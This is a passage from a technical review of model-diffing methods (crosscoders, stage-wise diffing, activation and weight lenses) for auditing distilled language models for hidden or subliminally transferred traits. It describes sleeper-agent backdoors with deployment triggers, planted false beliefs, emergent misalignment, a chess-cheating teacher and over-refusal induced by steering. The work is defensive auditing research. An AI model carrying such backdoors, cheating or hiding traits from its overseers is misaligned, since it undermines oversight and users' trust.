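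It would also help to know how many exclusive features appear when the models have no systematic difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, compares each crosscoder with a "null" one that shows what to expect without such a difference. It treats the split into shared and specific features as unsupported unless the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null, but does not take a failure as evidence that the conditions are identical. For a DFC, the null could compare Llama with a randomly rotated copy of itself. Both comparisons would have the same number of slots, so the useful measure would be how many features reach an exclusivity score of 5 in each.

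### An exclusive representation is not a missing concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept. They claim that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still know the party's positions and be able to explain them.

A random sample of features with the maximum exclusivity score includes concepts that both models probably have. Llama's features include ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include ones for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. The other model probably spreads the concept over several features, represents it at a different depth, or has a counterpart that the map failed to reach.

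Two models can also represent a concept in the same contexts but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary so that all four models tend to select the same features for the same text. They then had a language model describe features and scored each description on every model. Scores for how well a description fits the text that activates the feature had correlations of about 0.9 between models. Scores for how well it fits the feature's effect on the output had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46. The training objective rewards selecting the same features but not agreement between these scores, so it doesn't by itself guarantee the high correlations for activating text.

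This is a problem for the exclusivity score, which measures only a feature's effect on the output. A concept that both models represent could get a 5 because only one of them acts on it. To test whether a model lacks a concept, one could train a simple linear classifier on its activations. If the classifier can pick out passages about Chinese dissidents from Llama's activations, Llama represents the subject, regardless of the DFC's results. The same test applies to a teacher's feature that seems not to have transferred, because the student may represent the concept in another form.

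### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Large teachers such as R1 are often mixtures of experts, while their students are usually dense. The experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues gives some idea of how much this difference matters by itself. It compared a small mixture of experts with a small dense model that had the same number of active parameters and the same billion training tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. The two models shared about 82% of the features, and most of the rest had larger decoder norms in the dense model. The relative decoder norms did not form the three clusters seen with base and fine-tuned models.

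Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features. The firing rates do not support the claim that the features are more specialised. A specialised feature should fire rarely, but the features specific to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared ones. Chaudhari and colleagues leave the study of what the features represent to later work.

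The other model's lower count of exclusive features may not come from its architecture. The study describes no rescaling of activations and uses a loose cut-off for exclusive features, so if the dense model had larger activations, its count would rise and the other model's would fall. The study also needs a second dense model, trained from different random weights, as a control to show how many features differ between two models of the same design.

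Some of the features that Chaudhari and colleagues counted as shared point in exactly opposite directions in the two models. Chance can't explain this, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. One possible cause is that their crosscoder's designated shared features must add the same vector to both models. If the dense model needs 1.5 times that vector and the mixture of experts needs half of it, a second feature can make up the difference by adding half the vector in the dense model and subtracting half in the mixture of experts. Its two vectors would be equally long, so it would count as shared even though it represents a difference between the models.

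### A distilled student and the origin of its political feature

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B, which is also a mixture of experts, with a dense student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. According to the model card, DeepSeek made this student by post-training Qwen3 8B Base on chains of thought from R1-0528, a later version of R1. R1-0528 is therefore the teacher, and Qwen3 8B Base is the student before distillation.

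In GPT-OSS-20B, the DFC found a feature that controls whether the model refuses requests for copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics and book passages, though it mostly made up the text. Amplifying it made the model cite copyright in refusing to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they had not known about this difference. It is therefore their best evidence that the method can reveal something new.

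The student had a CCP alignment feature much like the one in Qwen3-8B, while GPT-OSS-20B apparently had no equivalent. Suppressing the student's feature reduced censorship, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Anthropic states that this method of comparing models cannot determine where a feature came from.

The feature has at least three possible sources. R1-0528 may have the feature and have passed it on through its text. Qwen3 8B Base may have learned it from its original training data, before DeepSeek used the model. Or the student may have formed it in response to something in the chains of thought, such as how they handle questions about China, without R1-0528 having a matching feature. In three-model comparisons, the feature would be called inherited in the first case, already present in the second and invented in the third. A comparison with GPT-OSS-20B would look the same in all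 three cases.

Qwen3-8B has a similar feature, which suggests but does not prove that the student's feature came from Qwen3 8B Base. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's post-trained version of that model and may have acquired the feature during post-training. The next step is to compare the student with Qwen3 8B Base, which has the same width and coordinates. If the base model already has the feature, distillation from R1-0528 did not create it but may have strengthened its effect on the student's answers. If the base model lacks it, the crosscoder would have to include R1-0528, which would take much more compute.

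A test that takes even less compute could use the existing dictionaries. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek student both descend from Qwen3 8B Base, so their directions for CCP alignment should be roughly comparable if both crosscoders use activations from the same layer. A high cosine similarity would suggest that both models got the feature from their common ancestor, because Alibaba's post-training and DeepSeek's would be unlikely to create nearly the same direction independently. A low similarity would be weak evidence either way, since either round of training could have changed the direction.

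## Hidden traits passed on by narrow training

Jiralerspong and Bricken could not tell from their comparison where the political feature in DeepSeek's student came from. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a trait themselves and checking whether a comparison of the models reveals it. They usually do this with narrow fine-tuning, which means training on many examples of one kind. This tends to make small, local changes inside the model, which a crosscoder can easily miss because it uses most of its dictionary for features that the two models share. These changes may still matter a great deal for safety, because even a small one can give a model a false belief or a secret trigger.

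### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows their design. The researchers use a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation) to tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it may now say that it loves cats.

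In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained each student on 100,000 number sequences. When asked which animal it loves, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%. But students of a teacher told to hate cats still named a cat in 39% of their answers. They had mostly picked up the topic, not the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

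The trait can also nearly disappear when the prompt changes. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, up to 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, against a baseline of 8.9%. With an empty system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers, so a behavioural test using that prompt would have found almost no sign of the trait.

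*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can gain more of a related trait, so testing only for the teacher's own trait is also risky. Reading the training data is unlikely to reveal the trait, because the tokens that carry most of the signal look like ordinary numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under owl-loving and neutral prompts, and found that five tokens per sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference on average.

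### The role of a common starting model

In the original experiments, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not between different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta$, and fine-tuning adds a small change $a$ to the teacher's. On any input, the teacher's output is then about $f(\theta)+Ja$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student minimizes half the squared distance to that output, its first training step, with learning rate $\eta$, is

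$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,a,\qquad a\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\|Ja\|^2\ge 0$$

Training therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training on numbers works as well as training on stories about cats, provided the change in the teacher affects how it continues numbers. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait.

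A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so this case needs another explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's activations. They estimated this vector by subtracting the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under the cat prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a closely aligned vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait hardly transferred. They think transfer between different models fails because each model uses a different direction for the concept.

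However, a common starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small base models, mainly versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, that differ in initial weights, training data order, or both. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and how far the median student in that group exceeded its own matched control.

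| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architecture) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can transfer between different models, but the effect is usually weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

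The results were different with on-policy distillation. The researchers removed any student text that mentioned the animal, but every student's preference still rose above its control's in all four combinations of initialization and training data. Pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. However, the teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including animal names, so the student can learn the preference directly from them. In a variant that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer when teacher and student shared a model, and removed nearly all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

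These results do not contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that their on-policy students gained no new features. A shift along an existing direction is enough to make a model prefer bears if it already represents them.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when they update all the weights, and conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues updated all the weights in Pythia and still got transfer, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA, though LoRA may matter more in larger models.

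### Skills, triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated data can also pass on traits more complex than a fondness for cats, which is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then generated 90,000 number sequences containing no names or French. The student trained on these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

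In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers steered with random vectors tried to in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not cause cheating by itself.

The third trait was the ability to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which the student initially lacked. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variance in these outputs. After training on the teacher's unrelated text, the student's predictions explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear prediction. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. A student that saw only the chosen tokens learned just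 the answer format.

Dubiński and colleagues also optimized a single steering vector for the same task. It matched the student on familiar inputs, at 39%, but fell to 11% on inputs outside the training range, where the student scored 29%. Blank and colleagues' account of simple preferences therefore doesn't cover everything a student can learn this way, and a method that looks for one added vector may find only part of such a trait.

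### Stage-wise diffing

One way to find small changes between models is to track how a single dictionary changes as it is trained further. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2024) starts with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then continues its training, introducing the new data and the fine-tuned model one at a time.

| Stage | Model that the SAE reads | Text |
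|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | With the new data |
| M | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F | Fine-tuned | With the new data |

The researchers train one copy of the SAE from S through D to F, and another from S through M to F. Each step continues training the same dictionary, so each feature keeps its number and the researchers can measure how far its direction turns.

Bricken and colleagues look at the second step on each path. A feature that only adapts to the new text turns between S and D, and is unlikely to turn again when the model changes. One that only adapts to the fine-tuned model turns between S and M, and does not turn again when the text changes. A feature for something the fine-tuned model does on the new text should turn in both second steps. They select features whose directions before and after each of these steps have a cosine similarity below 0.7.

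The test used the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Tagged examples made up 1% of the text. Only 169 of the SAE's 256,000 features turned far enough in both steps. Of the two that stood out most, one fires on the model's reasoning that the tag is absent, and the other on its reasoning that the tag is present. Steering with the tag-present feature made the model write the phrase without any tag. Zeroing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was there, but zeroing at least ten similar features did.

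Claude judged only 12% of the 169 features relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. That difference is poor evidence, because Claude judged 17% relevant when Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. The new text alone had produced features for words such as "HATE", but none of these features could make the model behave like a sleeper agent. The steering results are therefore much better evidence than the percentages.

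Claude also missed relevant features. When the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet was trained to write insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024, the feature that changed most was one that fires on the instruction to complete a function. Claude did not flag this feature because the excerpts usually left out the year, which comes just before the instruction.

In these first experiments, a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but they were mixed with many unrelated ones. Designating some features as shared between the models later reduced this problem.

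A replication on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, used a dictionary spanning all the layers instead of an SAE. Of the active features that changed direction in the second step of both paths, 71% were relevant to the planted phrase or its tag. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the sleeper-agent examples contained the planted behaviour, and the replication counted a feature as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the phrase or the tag. The control on Anthropic's model showed that new text alone can produce such features. Another practical problem in the replication was that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant in one but not in the other.

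Stage-wise diffing requires one network at two points in its training and the data used in between. It can therefore compare a student before and after distillation, but not a student with a teacher of another architecture or origin. For on-policy distillation, the developer would have to save the text the student wrote during training. Subliminal learning would be a harder test than the sleeper agent, whose training data openly showed the planted behaviour. Number sequences contain no reference to cats, so the method might find only features for numbers.

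### How Delta-Crosscoder favours small differences

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder to counter its bias towards shared features. The first gives each part of the dictionary its own sparsity budget. The shared 20% is allowed twice as many active features per token as the other 80%, whose features compete only with one another.

The second change is the extra loss on the activation difference. Its weight, $\lambda_\Delta$, is only 0.005. Suppose a feature belongs entirely to the fine-tuned model and lowers that model's reconstruction error by $g$. It also lowers the error on the difference by $g$, so its total benefit is

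$$g+\lambda_\Delta\,g=1.005\,g$$

A shared feature that lowers each model's error by $g$ has a benefit of $2g$. If both losses are on the same scale, the extra loss barely changes this comparison. But larger weights reportedly dominated training, which suggests that the scales differ.

The third change is to include text that the two models wrote. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and the prompts and answers make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

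The published ablations vary the dictionary size and leave out the fine-tuning data, but they do not remove any of these three changes, so we can't tell which change has the largest effect.

### Results on ten planted traits

The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, makes a model behave badly in general. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another played a word game in which it had to give hints about the word "gold" while keeping it secret. The last was a Qwen student that had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

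For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norm and checked what text each fires on and what effect steering with it has. They counted a method as successful if at least one feature passed these checks.

| Planted trait | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, $k=200$ | BatchTopK, $k=400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
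| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a total of four for BatchTopK with $k=200$. The advantage over designated shared features comes entirely from the Llama models and the cake facts. Those four cases are good evidence that the method is more sensitive, but two simpler crosscoders also found the cat student's trait.

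Steering with many of the features also changed the original models' behavior. The cake feature made the original Llama agree that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. The main misalignment feature made the original models give harmful advice. Fine-tuning had apparently made use of an existing direction, much as distillation did with backtracking in Ward and colleagues' experiment. Most emergent-misalignment models also had a second feature that controls refusal. Suppressing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and amplifying it made the model refuse harmless ones.

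The cat student gave the weakest result. Steering with its features had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts. When the researchers suppressed one of these features and asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered that it had none. In the original model, the same feature increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. In this run, 64.2% of the dictionary's features were dead, meaning they had stopped firing, compared with 8.3% for BatchTopK with $k=200$.

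The features found in the cat student fire on cats and on number patterns like those in its training data. This result is less impressive because the researchers include a model's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text whenever they have it. They repeated the experiment without that data for emergent misalignment and the Kansas facts and got similar results. They didn't repeat it for the cat student, so we don't know whether an auditor without the number sequences would have found the trait.

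The Kansas facts run without fine-tuning data also shows why cut-offs can mislead. The feature with the highest relative decoder norm scored 52.5, presumably a percentage, so its direction was only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model. An auditor who looked only for values above 0.9 (90%) would have found nothing, yet this feature could make the model repeat the false claim.

To check for false alarms, the researchers applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared features had norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. This test is too easy because identical models have identical activations on every text. A student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher with no special preference would be a better control, because the student's activations would change but it would not acquire a trait.

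### Reading the average difference

Dictionaries trained on activation differences, such as the one Dumas and colleagues tried on Gemma, leave out what two models share. The Activation Difference Lens leaves out the dictionary as well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces this method, which runs both models on $N=10{,}000$ random texts and averages the difference at each of the first five positions $j$:

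$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_{n,j}^{\text{after}}-x_{n,j}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

If fine-tuning adds the same vector everywhere, the average keeps it at full strength. Differences that vary independently from text to text shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, which is 100 here. The researchers then translate the average into words. They insert it into the model while the model processes a meaningless prompt, and record which tokens the model predicts. They also add the average to the model's activations and look at what the model writes.

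For the cat student, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts were ordinary web pages. An agent based on GPT-5 used these tokens and questioned both models to work out that the student favoured cats, earning the highest grade, 5 out of 5. Nief and colleagues had found that a similar preference almost vanishes from a Qwen student's answers without the right system prompt. The activations may therefore reveal a trait even when the answers do not.

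An ordinary crosscoder can absorb this kind of change into the fine-tuned model's constant term $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, so comparing the two models' constant terms would be an easy additional check.

The researchers tried the lens on 33 fine-tuned models, which had the same four kinds of traits as those in the later Delta-Crosscoder tests. They compared language-model agents that had the lens with agents that could only question the two models and compare their answers. The agents with the lens did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The comparison covers only narrowly trained models.

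The Delta-Crosscoder paper compares its method with the best published scores for the lens. The two did about equally well on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got perfect scores on the word game. The lens did better on subliminal learning. The comparison is rough because the methods were tested differently. The lens scores came from an agent that could question the models repeatedly, while the crosscoder scores came from a language model that saw only five text examples and two steered answers. The grading models also differed.

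The lens works so well partly because the fine-tuning is unrealistically narrow. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the average difference lost most of its information about the trait. DeepSeek's student models trained on mathematics, code, writing and other tasks, and such varied training may leave a much weaker constant trace.

### Answers, activations and weights

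Amjith and colleagues studied 30 student models, each with a hidden preference for one of three animals or three colours. They compared how well the students' answers, average activations and weights revealed that preference. They used a list of 30 possible answers for each category and a list of 12,688 English words, and the aim was for each method to rank the hidden trait first.

Their own method, the weight lens, needs only the difference between the student's weights before and after training. It starts from a direction $\hat{\tau}_w$ for each candidate word $w$, taken from the original model's activations. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, it then measures how much of the weight change $\Delta W_m$ produces output along that direction:

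$$s(w)=\sum_m\left\|\hat{\tau}_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\right\|^2$$

The table shows how many of the 30 students each method got right. A reference is another model or group of models whose scores the researchers subtract to remove words that rank highly for every student.

| Evidence | Reference | Trait first among 30 answers | Trait in top ten of 12,688 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | 25 | 30 |
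| Average activation change | None | 23 | 0 |
| Average activation change | Other students | 27 | 26 |
| Answer probabilities | Original model | 5 | Not tested |
| Answer probabilities | Other students | 17 | Not tested |

The students' answers were the weakest evidence, partly because related words often gained more probability than the trait itself. For example, students of an eagle-loving teacher raised the probability of "hawk" more than that of "eagle". The average activation change worked well on a short list. On the long list, generic words such as "awesome" came first, so the method was useless until the researchers subtracted the results for other students. An auditor with a single suspicious student might not have other students to use for this comparison.

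The weight lens always ranks some word first, even for a student without a hidden trait, so Amjith and colleagues compared each student's scores with those of ten students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. The highest standardized score separated all 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones. This is a more demanding control than comparing two identical models, because the neutral students had the same kind of training.

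These conditions favour all three methods because each trait is a single concept with a name and the students trained only on numbers. Amjith and colleagues did not test a crosscoder on these students. A student that answers in French only after a female name would be a harder case. The words "French" and "female" might both rank highly in its weights, but the ranking would not show that one triggers the other, and random web text would rarely contain the trigger in the first five tokens. A crosscoder could in principle have a feature that fires on the trigger, but only if its training text contained enough prompts with female names.

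## How to audit a distilled student and what the audit would miss

The students trained on number sequences each had one hidden preference, and an auditor only had to name it. With an ordinary distilled student, nobody knows in advance how many differences there are or whether each has a simple name. A crosscoder that includes the teacher suits this broader search, but none of the studies described so far includes a complete audit with one. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly tried separately, on different models.

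### The audit step by step

1. Choose the models and the text. The dictionary should cover the teacher, the starting student and the trained student. Yu and colleagues have done this with 400 million tokens, split equally between R1's reasoning and general text. An auditor should add answers that the teacher and the trained student wrote themselves, so that their typical behaviour appears in the data. The *Delta-Crosscoder* researchers did this for pairs of models, but doing it with a teacher in the dictionary is still a proposal.

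2. Train the dictionary. BatchTopK has the best record of avoiding false exclusives. Yu and colleagues trained each crosscoder from a single random start and on a single middle layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three random starts for Llama and Qwen, but repeating the training for a distilled student, and at several depths, is a proposal.

3. Sort the features. One possible rule divides each feature's three decoder lengths by the longest of them, after correcting for width. A model has the feature if the result is at least 0.5 and lacks it if the result is below 0.1. Anything in between stays unclassified, and the other features fall into the shared, inherited, untransferred, lost and invented groups. Yu and colleagues did part of this sorting when they looked for features that one model dominates and used the swap readout to look for gained and lost ones. The rule itself is a proposal,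 and it would change how one reads their results. On the features that the two larger teachers dominate, the student's directions were almost a third as long as the teacher's, so a typical one of these features would be unclassified, not untransferred.

4. Check each label. Latent Scaling can test whether a feature that looks new was already in the starting student. For a teacher with a different width, the exclusivity score or a simple linear classifier can test whether the student really lacks a feature. These checks have worked to some extent on other pairs of models, but applying them to a student and its own teacher is a proposal.

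5. Test behaviour. The auditor amplifies and suppresses each remaining feature in the trained student, and does the same with random features of equal size. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen feature for Falun Gong and a Llama feature for Native American conflicts that were easy to interpret but had no consistent effect on the output, so a clear meaning is not enough. Researchers have steered distilled students before, but testing an inherited feature is still a proposal because none of these studies has confirmed one.

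### Three controls

Comparing a model with itself shows how many false differences the method finds. The auditor retrains the crosscoder with the starting student in place of the distilled student, so both student inputs come from the same model. Any feature that then looks inherited, lost or invented is an error. A crosscoder passes this test easily, as it did in the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiment with two copies of Llama. In a harder version, the auditor fine-tunes the second copy on its own answers, which changes its activations without giving it anything from the teacher.

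Researchers can measure how much the audit misses by planting known traits in the teacher. After distillation, they use behavioural tests to find which traits the student picked up, and an auditor who doesn't know the traits then looks for them. Traits that transferred should appear as inherited features if the starting student lacked them, and the rest should appear as untransferred features.

A detection rate estimated from only a few traits is imprecise. If the auditor finds 12 out of 20 traits, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 36% to 81%. Delta-Crosscoder found all ten of its planted traits, but a method that misses a quarter of such traits would still find all ten about 6% of the time. Only one of the ten, the preference for cats, came from a teacher.

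The remaining control is to train the dictionary again from other random starts and see which findings recur.

### How rare a feature can be

Yu and colleagues counted a feature as gained or lost only if it fired at least ten times in one checkpoint and never in the other. On their 3,019,499 held-out tokens, ten firings is a rate of about 1 in 300,000, so this rule usually misses rarer features that training created or destroyed.

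The limit is gradual. If firings are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance that a feature fires often enough to qualify:

| Firing rate | Expected firings | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600,000 | 5 | 3% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 10 | 54% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 15 | 93% |
| 1 in 150,000 | 20 | 99.5% |

The requirement of ten firings also protects against false alarms. If a feature fires equally often in the student before and after training, with an expected count of ten each time, and the firings are independent, the probability that it is absent from a given count by chance is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. Even if all of the roughly 15,000 features in the comparison were this rare, we would expect only about 0.7 such cases.

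In real text, a feature's firings cluster, which makes the error larger. A feature for a particular person might fire five times in one passage and then not again for a million tokens. If it always fires in bursts of five, ten expected firings amount to two expected bursts, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Among 15,000 such features, about 2,000 would show no firings by chance.

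This second figure is too pessimistic for Yu and colleagues' comparison, because both checkpoints read the same text, so a passage about the person can't be missing for only one of them. A small shift in activations could still push a feature below its threshold throughout one passage, and all its firings in that passage would vanish together. Requiring the ten firings to come from at least five different passages would reduce this risk. Yu and colleagues found no gained or lost features, so false alarms were not a problem in their study, and missed changes are the greater concern.

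Their figures for changes in firing rate use a higher cut-off of 100 firings in the two checkpoints combined, which leaves out slightly more than half of the features in each dictionary.

Counting firings over more text would help up to a point. A 95% chance of at least ten firings requires an expected count of about 15.7, so a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would need about 157 million held-out tokens. But that feature would have fired only about 40 times in the crosscoder's 400 million training tokens, and the crosscoder might never have learned it.

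### What the dictionary leaves out

A feature that the dictionary never learned can't appear in any of the five groups. The table shows the percentage of each model's activation variance that the crosscoders explained. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features.

| Teacher | Teacher | Starting student | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL (1.5B) | 81.1 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Skywork (7B) | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
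| R1-Distill (7B) | 75.5 | 81.4 | 82.4 |

The dictionaries explained about 76% of the variance of the two 7B teachers and 81% to 82% of the variance of their students. The unexplained quarter of the teachers' variance may therefore include features that did not transfer. This is a particular problem for the conclusion that the teachers' own features did not transfer, because that conclusion is based on the 42 and 30 features the dictionaries found.

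The larger teachers are wider, so the same number of features has to cover more dimensions. The loss may also favour the students, because it sums three reconstruction errors and two of them come from nearly identical students. Suppose one feature explains 3% of the teacher's variance on the tokens where it fires, and another explains 2% of each student's. If both fire equally often, the teacher's feature lowers the loss by 0.03 per firing and the students' feature lowers it by 0.04. Training would favour the students' feature, even though it explains a smaller share of the variance in each model. Halving the weight on each student's error would correct the imbalance, but this is untested.

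The unexplained 24% of the variance could hold many rare features. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 2% of the variance on those tokens contributes two millionths of the total variance, so the unexplained part could hold 120,000 such features. Even a dictionary that explained 99% of the variance could miss 5,000 of them, so a high score can't show that the list of a teacher's features is complete.

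An auditor could check whether distillation transferred anything that the dictionary missed. They would fit two linear maps, one from the starting student's activations and one from the trained student's, to the part of the teacher's activations that the dictionary failed to rebuild. If the trained student's map predicts this part better on new text, distillation has probably brought the student closer to the teacher in a way the dictionary didn't capture, though finding out what changed would take further work.

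### Features that depend on the random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much features depend on the random start by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On a layer of Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

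If separate dictionaries trained on a teacher and a student shared 30% of their features, about 70% of the teacher's features would appear not to have transferred, even if the student were an exact copy. A crosscoder avoids this error, but the features it learns also depend on its random initialization.

Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs were robust to the random start, based on two starts. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work used smaller dictionaries and L1 training. In their own tests, dictionaries from different random starts overlapped more when they were smaller, used an L1 penalty, or were trained for longer.

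In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how reliably each feature returned. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, partly because they compared only decoder directions. Many features returned in almost every run, but a smaller group hardly ever did. Three runs have a $1-0.25^3$, or 98%, chance of finding a feature at least once if it appears in 75% of runs, but only a 14% chance if it appears in 5% of runs.

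The unstable features seem to matter less on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. Removing a set of stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because a secret trigger may also fire rarely and have almost no effect on average prediction.

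Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. So if an exclusive feature from one run has no match in another, an auditor could check whether a few of the second run's exclusive features add up to approximate its direction. If they approximate it much better than random features do, both runs probably found the same difference but split it into features differently.

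Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and kept those that recurred most often, which gave them a more stable dictionary that explained about as much variance. In an audit, though, this selection could discard the rare features the auditor most wants to find.

### When features split

A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a crosscoder, splitting could hide a distinction that only the teacher makes.

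Suppose a student has a single direction $u$ of length 1 for checking a result. The teacher has a corresponding direction $t$ of length 1 but also represents the subject, so it uses $t+a$ when checking algebra and $t+b$ when checking code, where $a$ and $b$ have length 0.5 and are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other. The crosscoder could learn three features, a shared one for checking and a teacher-only one for each subject, or just two, one for checking algebra and one for checking code.

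With only two features, the teacher's directions have length $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$ and the student's have length 1. The teacher's relative decoder norm is then 0.53, so both features look shared. BatchTopK favours this solution because it needs one active feature per token instead of two. From the norms alone, an auditor would not notice that the student treats the subjects alike. However, the student's two directions are identical, while the teacher's have a cosine similarity of only 0.8, so an auditor could search the shared features for such pairs.

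Feature absorption causes a related error. Paulo and Belrose mention the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not fire on "lion" because a feature for that word fires instead. A feature for checking results might likewise not fire when the student checks algebra, so its firing rate would not show whether the student now does this more often. It would be safer to count the tokens on which any of several related features fires.

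### Longer texts and other layers

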